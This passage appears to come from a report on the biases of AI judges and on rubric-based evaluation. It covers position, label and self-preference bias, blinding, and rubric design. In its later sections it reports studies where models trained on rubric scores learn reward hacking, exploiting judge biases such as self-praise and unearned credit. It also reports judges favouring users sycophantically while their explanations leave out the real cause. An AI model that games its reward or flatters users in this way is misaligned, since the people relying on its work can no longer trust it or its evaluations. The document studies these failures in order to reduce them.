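The AI judges also had to explain their choices, and they often used the same criterion to support a different text after the labels changed. When a judge discussed rule-following in both comparisons of the same two texts, its argument switched to the other text in 30% of cases. When the criterion was clarity, this happened in only 9%. The police chief experiments found the same shifting of criteria, but here the researchers could observe it within the same judge.

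A developer can't rely on the judge's explanations to reveal the bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false dates to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% when the dates were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the dates.

The preference for human authors may be less uniform in newer models. In Popov's first study, Sonnet 5.5 gave higher scores to texts with an AI's name than to the same texts with a neutral name or "Sergey". All three judges favoured human names on the AI-written texts, but only by 0.11 to 0.13 points. A direct choice between "human" and "AI" probably also gives the label more influence than a filename does.

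### Telling a model to answer as if it did not know

Telling people to ignore what they know often fails, and telling an AI model to do so can make its answers worse. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's gender (two options) and race (four), which made 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left both out and called the person "they". They treated the model's answers to these as its blinded answers and measured how close its other answers to the same question came to them.

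They measured answers in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln(chance of "yes" ÷ chance of "no")

A 50% chance of "yes" is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit, and 98% is about 3.85. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer, in either direction:

| What the model saw or was told | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
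| "Ignore race and gender" | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| A redacted copy of the case, after the full one | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. Some of the average differences between groups shrank, but the model could overcorrect in individual decisions. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without an instruction, and female applicants by 1.95 logits when told to answer as if it did not know.

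These distances can exaggerate the practical effect. A shift of 3.85 logits moves a model's probability from 50% to 98%, but it also moves one from 99.9% to 99.998%, which would change almost no decisions. Part of the distance may also come from the rewording, since changing "she" to "they" alters the text as well as hiding the gender. The rewording can't explain why the instructions increased the distance, because the blinded answer stayed the same.

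A model has an option that people lack, which is to ask a copy of itself that never saw the information:

1. The model removes the biasing details from the case.
2. It sends the redacted case to a new copy of itself.
3. The copy answers, knowing nothing of the original conversation.
4. The first model reads that answer and gives its own.

When Christian and Mazor supplied answers from correctly redacted cases, both models mostly adopted them. The models' final answers were closer to the blinded ones than they were with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

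The method worked less well for disputes between the user and somebody else. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 of these, each with both sides' accounts, and varied only which account belonged to the user. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when the position was the user's. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, it overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94 logits. The researchers then showed it the verdict of another copy, whose prompt identified the two parties only by random letters. GPT-4.1 accepted that verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user, and 76% when it did not.

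Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The uneven acceptance shows that the user's identity still mattered after the model had received an unbiased verdict, but not that the model recognised its own bias. Either way, it is safer to use the blinded copy's verdict directly, because the model given the user's identity does not need to approve it.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are much older than the models in Popov's study, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current ones.

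### Judging both orders

An AI judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first, so a developer can vary the order but can't hide it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, showed judges 500 pairs with the better answer first, then reversed the order. After the reversal, 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

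A test that always puts the better answer in the same position can therefore lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. When the better answer came first, Qwen3-8B was right 86.4% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.6%. But Qwen3-8B picked the better answer in both orders only about 47% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude.

The usual remedy is to ask twice. Suppose a judge compares answers A and B:

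| Order | Verdict | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | "The first is better" | A |
| B, then A | "The first is better" | B |

The verdicts contradict each other, so the developer records a tie. If A had won both times, the developer would have recorded a win for A. The developer could instead average the judge's confidence across the two orders. If the judge puts the chance that A is better at 80% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 60%, which slightly favours A.

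Recording a tie when the verdict changes with the order of the answers makes sense if they are about equally good, but it discards a correct verdict if one is clearly better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that judging the answers in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a test where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

Soumik also reports that position bias has become negligible. When five models compared two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. But this test can miss position bias, because a judge can recognise identical answers as a tie and still be swayed by order when the answers differ. A judge can also favour the answer shown first in some pairs and the one shown second in others, which leaves no average bias but many verdicts that contradict each other when the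 order is swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with a tie in 33% of comparisons when it judged both orders, and in 12.5% when it also had to reason step by step and score several criteria. Since only the prompt had changed, many of the original ties must have been contradictory verdicts.

### Judges that prefer their own style

Even when every label is hidden, a judge still sees the writing itself. Popov's second study tested whether judges favour texts from their own developer's models when the filename is neutral. A high average score for those texts would not be enough to show this, because the judge may be generous to all texts or the texts may be good. Suppose a judge usually scores half a point higher than the other judges, and the other judges give its own developer's texts 6.0. Its expected score for those texts is 6.5, so a score of 7.0 would include half a point of self-preference.

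By this measure, Argon favoured its own family's texts by 0.55 points and Sol by 0.34, while Sonnet marked its own family's texts down by 0.28. The labels had a smaller effect. Argon gave its family's texts 0.16 points more when the filename correctly named Gemini than when it named a rival, and Sol and Sonnet each gave theirs 0.02 more when the filename was correct. Blinding these judges would therefore leave most of the self-preference in place.

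Earlier research found that language models can recognise their own writing to some extent, so an AI judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it. It may also prefer familiar text without identifying the writer. These two explanations are hard to separate, and redaction can solve neither problem. Self-preference is not always an error, since a model may write in a certain way because that way is better.

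In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written papers. Human annotators who compared the pairs preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%, so the AI reviewers had probably rewarded something other than quality. That result came from a simulation, however. Leysen and colleagues cite a study of real peer review in which AI-assisted reviews at first seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the papers' quality.

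Using a judge from a different developer avoids the most direct form of self-preference. Rewriting both answers in one neutral style would reduce self-preference further, but the rewriting model could introduce errors or hide real differences in clarity.

Formatting is easier to remove. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bold text and lists. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. If the developer doesn't want layout to be judged, software can strip the formatting from both answers before the judge sees them.

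### What the remedies achieve and cost

Soumik compared several remedies by how often the judge agreed with the human or reference verdict. MT-Bench contains people's choices between chatbot answers, many of them close:

| Method | Calls per comparison | Claude Sonnet 4, MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4, LLMBar | GPT-4o, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 1 | 58.0% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
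| Scores on five criteria | 1 | 60.0% | 65.5% | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.2% | 65.5% | 87.0% | 76.4% |
| Both orders | 2 | 58.8% | 68.2% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| All three combined | 2 | 69.5% | 71.0% | 78.0% | 65.3% |

On MT-Bench, the combined method's gains for these two models are too large to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not clearly benefit from any method. Step-by-step reasoning is the best default, because it needs only one call and did not noticeably hurt any of the five models on either test. Judging both orders is worth a second call mainly when the answers are close. A cheap model can be the better choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method agreed with people most often, at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015.

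Another approach corrects the judge's confidence afterwards. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the first answer is better in many comparisons where that answer is much longer, but people chose it in only 65% of them. The correction lowers the 80% to 65%. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes software that searches for such patterns in a numerical summary of each pair of answers, so the developer doesn't have to list the biases in advance. Across five datasets, it typically reduced errors linked to position by 64%, to length by 60% and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The best rival methods reduced them by 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

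This takes one call per comparison instead of two, but it needs human verdicts to learn from. Its advantage was clearest on datasets with over 10,000 verdicts, and it had little or none on the two smallest, with about 700 and 3,000. Because those verdicts are taken as correct, the corrected judge learns people's biases, as a reward model does.

### Where blinding is easier than with people

Redaction takes almost no work when the irrelevant feature is separate from the text. Software can replace a filename or drop an author line without error, whereas staff at the National Institutes of Health needed hours to redact each grant application. Clues inside the text are still a problem. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own redacted cases for Christian and Mazor, it never stated the person's race or gender, but 18% to 33% of the cases still contained a gendered pronoun.

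A developer who reveals a name by mistake can also start again with a new copy of the model, which has no memory of the unredacted version, whereas a human reviewer can't forget the name. But the new copy keeps whatever the model learned in training, which may include a published paper and its authors. Popov avoided this by using texts that had never been online.

The biggest advantage of AI judges over human reviewers is that they are easier to test for bias. Huber and colleagues needed hundreds of reviewers to measure the effect of a Nobel laureate's name, because each reviewer could judge the paper only once. Popov could have the same AI judge rate the same text under every label, for about a third of a cent per rating. A developer can even test a single decision for bias, as long as the judge rates each version several times. One changed rating proves little, because Leysen and colleagues'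 AI reviewers gave a different rating in 5% to 38% of cases when they reviewed an identical paper again.

Repetition removes random error but not a bias that every copy shares, so a hundred copies of one model are not like a jury of a hundred people. Using different models makes the judgments more independent, but the models can still share a bias. In the same study, six models' rankings of the papers correlated at only 0.15 to 0.66, yet all six marked down papers credited to an AI author. Test results also apply only to the set-up tested. Sonnet's response to its own name reversed when it received the files through a different tool, so a developer needs to test again after changing the model, the prompt or the way the text is delivered.

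## Written rubrics for AI judges

Blinding hides a label from an AI judge, but the judge still has to decide what makes an answer good. A developer can decide much of this in advance by writing a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score dimensions such as clarity and accuracy separately, from atomic rubrics, which list small statements that are each true or false of the answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, uses atomic rubrics.

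### Scoring one answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer does, and negative points if it describes a mistake. An AI judge decides whether each criterion is true of the answer, and software adds up the points.

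Suppose a user writes that their 70-year-old father has had chest pain for an hour, and asks what to do. An invented rubric in this style might give:

| Criterion | Points | True of this answer? | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks about other symptoms and medicines | +5 | No | 0 |
| Explains why chest pain can be an emergency | +3 | No | 0 |
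| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No | 8 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that puts the total on a scale from 0 to 1. Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion true and 0 if not:

score = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive criteria) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative criteria)] ÷ Σ |wₖ| (all criteria)

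The answer scores (10 + 2 + 8) ÷ 28, or 0.71. If it had also suggested waiting, it would have scored 0.43. A blank answer would score 0.29, because it avoids the one listed mistake.

Even physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts on 34 general criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were generally strict or lenient. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Test writers can therefore remove a small part of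 the disagreement by writing fuller conversations.

### What brings an AI judge closer to people

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, different versions of the same rubrics for scoring school essays and checking whether AI outputs had followed instructions. They measured the models' agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of items. Tau is 1 if the raters always agree on the order and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

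The table shows the results for instruction-following and for word choice in one set of essays, where GPT-4o improved most:

| How the judge received the criteria | GPT-4o, word choice | Llama, word choice | GPT-4o, instructions | Llama, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one call | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One call per criterion | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| One call per criterion, with examples and any available context | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

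Separate calls made by far the biggest difference on instruction-following. If no items were tied, the rise from 0.17 to 0.46 would mean that GPT-4o ordered 73% of pairs as people did, up from 58%. When the models judged every requirement in one call, they tended to answer "yes" to all of them. This resembles the halo effect, and judging each requirement in a separate call is like scoring each interview answer before hearing the next. Examples helped GPT-4o with every essay criterion, but their effect on Llama was mixed.

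Judging each criterion in a separate call may not always be worthwhile, since a rubric with 20 criteria then needs 20 calls. Mahmoud and colleagues compared separate calls with a single call on medical criteria, using several judges, most of them newer, and agreement with experts differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. They asked the judges for a short explanation of each verdict, which may have led them to consider each criterion separately even in a single call.

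Dividing a rubric into criteria doesn't reliably beat asking for one overall score. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.54 for overall scores and lower for separate verdicts. On the essays, separate criteria mostly did better only where the overall rubric was complicated. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people at 0.44 on those essays, and at 0.63 and 0.70 on two sets with simpler rubrics. Huynh and colleagues conclude that complexity tends to lower agreement, but the three sets also had different questions and writers.

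The method of combining the verdicts matters too. If the score is the share of five requirements met, an answer that follows four formatting rules but ignores the user's main request gets 80%. Weighting the requirements with points, as HealthBench does, avoids this as long as the physicians choose the points well.

Negatively worded criteria cause a more basic error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined an answer made up entirely of questions, correctly explained that the answer failed the criterion, and then recorded the criterion as met. It is safer to ask the judge whether the answer requests more information and let software subtract the points.

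### Locking the rubric and checking quotations

A judge can also apply the same rubric differently from one text to the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a system called RULERS:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, typically of 20 items. The software locks the checklist and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. The judge rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes numbered sentences as evidence. The software checks that each quotation really appears in the sentence cited.
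3. A formula converts the ratings into a score on the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored.

The lock is a form of precommitment. The last step corrects for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people, which has nothing to do with the rubric, so Hong and colleagues also applied it to scores from a simple prompt. They measured agreement with people by a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large errors count more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results were:

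| Texts | Simple prompt | Simple prompt, converted to the human scale | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The gains on essays are much too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gains over the converted scores on the other two tasks could be. Part of the advantage may also come from the conversion itself, because the formula used scores on several traits for RULERS but only one number per text for the simple prompt.

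The contributions of the lock and the quotations are less clear. On argumentative essays, removing either one lowered agreement from 0.71 to 0.68, and both differences are smaller than their standard errors. Requiring quotations still makes the scores easier to audit, because a teacher can look up the sentence that earned a point. But the software checks only that a quotation exists, not that it supports the rating, and no quotation can prove that an essay leaves something out. Locking also preserves any flaw in the original rubric, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

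### Five judges who agree with one another

Developers who use several AI judges may take disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. An inexpensive way to improve the rubric would then be to rewrite the disputed clauses until the judges agree. Han and Kim (2026) tested this method in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five judges from three companies and 129,770 requests, at a cost of about $237. They fixed their hypotheses and analyses in a dated record before the evaluation began, but kept the record themselves instead of using a public registry.

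An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the five judges, rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. On a set of news summaries, they found:

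| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The control showed that not just any rewriting would have had this effect. But the judges came no closer to the experts. Tau changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a large improvement is unlikely.

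Agreement among judges can rise while validity falls. Suppose a rubric includes the criterion "covers the important points". The experts and three of the five judges take this to mean the main events, while the other two judges take it to mean every fact in the article. On summaries where the two readings give different verdicts, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of judges agree, but the majority verdict matches the experts'. If the editing model then rewrites the criterion to require every fact, all 10 pairs agree, but all five judges contradict the experts. The editing model could not have determined from the judges' scores which reading was right.

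Han and Kim did not show that this happened with their summaries, but it fits the results. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and then a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. Three of the five judges, including the editing model, were Claude models, which may have made it easier for them to interpret the new wording in the same way.

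On two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because they rewrote only 5 of its 34 general criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the items.

### Training a model on its rubric score

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, especially for questions whose answers a computer can't check. The model writes several answers to a question, an AI judge scores each against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because the rubric score is the reward, the model can learn to exploit the judge's biases, as models do with the biases of human raters.

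Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to observe this. Their reward has the same form as the model at the start of this report:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The planted biases made the judge reward features such as particular words, a fixed layout and praise of the answer itself. In six of eight training runs, the small model Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias, and its reward kept rising while its ordinary score stalled or fell. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with no planted bias, but fell to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise. The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already had it early in training. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it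 makes sense, since training rewards such a feature along with the good answers before the model exploits it on its own.

The biases of real judges are unknown, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared a training judge with a stronger panel. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science ones, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92% of both. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated:

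share of wrong credits = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine, start → end | Science, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

The rise with the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because new credits probably include many borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to be wrong even without exploitation. By the end, about two-thirds of what the model seemed to be learning about medicine was how to earn credit that the judge gave by mistake. The model's score on HealthBench, an outside check, also suggests exploitation. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, but with the strong judge it kept nearly all of it.

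The 15% to 21% is harder to interpret because the panel may sometimes be wrong when its verdict and GPT-OSS-120B's differ. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. However, requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes an error by the panel less likely.

The judges made three main kinds of mistake, each roughly a third of the total. Suppose a criterion requires that the answer tell the user to call an ambulance and that it explain why. A judge might give credit for the advice without the explanation, for an explanation the answer only implies, or for general remarks about emergencies. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

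### Why a better judge is not enough

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

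The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in other respects. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers also became almost three times as long.

This is probably because most criteria give credit for including something. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues examined, such criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that checked facts or ruled something out accounted for 8.6%. This imbalance is easy to create because an expert can list the facts an answer should include but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might contain.

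Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular useful facts and one for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer that covers three of the facts scores 0.4. A longer answer that covers six facts and makes two false claims scores 0.6. Five more false claims would not lower its score, since it has already lost the only point for accuracy. The training results fit this pattern. The share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for accuracy and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

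The judges who weren't given the rubric, however, were using a different one that penalised length. Their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. The drop in factual correctness is more serious, because few people would want a medical answer to be more complete but less accurate. The study did not have doctors compare the two models' answers, which would have been a better test.

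### Dropping criteria and stopping early

A model can most easily exploit a criterion that earns the same reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. Every answer to the same question faced the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on new questions every 20 steps. For the largest model they trained, the stronger judge's scores out of 100 were:

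| Training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Half dropped at random | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline late in training but hardly changed the best score. Smaller models gained up to 3 points in medicine and about 5 in science, though in one case there was no gain. Removing 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than removing none, as did keeping every criterion but giving more weight to those that best separated good answers from bad. The reweighting may have done worse because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was already learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

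Random dropping works less well when criteria repeat one another. If two criteria require a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together.

Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout. In science, the model trained on every criterion scored 67.5 at its best, about 10 points more than the model with dropout scored late in training. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. A stronger judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 can find the peak, but it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

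Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

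Neither method supplies a criterion that the rubric lacks. If nothing in the rubric penalises false claims, a random selection of its criteria won't either. Developers can add criteria against a trick only after somebody has noticed it.

### Fixed rubrics and models that learn them

Fixed criteria are easier to exploit in model training than in hiring. Applicants are judged against them at most a few times, while a model in training may be scored against the same criteria thousands of times, changing a little after each. The longer the rubric stays fixed, the more chances the model has to find answers that score well without being good.

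Some developers therefore update the rubric as the model changes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe systems that revise the criteria using the model's outputs, its failures or new preference data. They warn of feedback loops and criteria that drift. For example, if the model begins to add a long disclaimer to every answer, an AI that writes new criteria from the best-scoring answers may treat disclaimers as a sign of quality and start to require them. People revising criteria after reading AI outputs can make the same mistake, but an automated system can repeat it many times before anyone checks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step but did not test it.

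Random dropping avoids this problem because the developer commits in advance to a full rubric and a rule for sampling from it. This protects against some exploitation without letting the model's outputs influence the criteria.

Updating is also easier to control if the developer uses different rubrics for training and testing. The training rubric can change whenever someone finds a new trick, while the test rubric stays fixed and never contributes to the reward. The test rubric also gives more weight to accuracy and to what an answer should leave out. If the training score rises while the test score falls, the developer knows that something is wrong without knowing which trick the model has found.

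Even a separate test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who uses it to choose among many saved versions of a model may pick one that scored well partly by luck, as with private testing on Arena, and partly because of flaws the test doesn't detect. The final comparison therefore needs new questions, and people should judge at least some of the answers.
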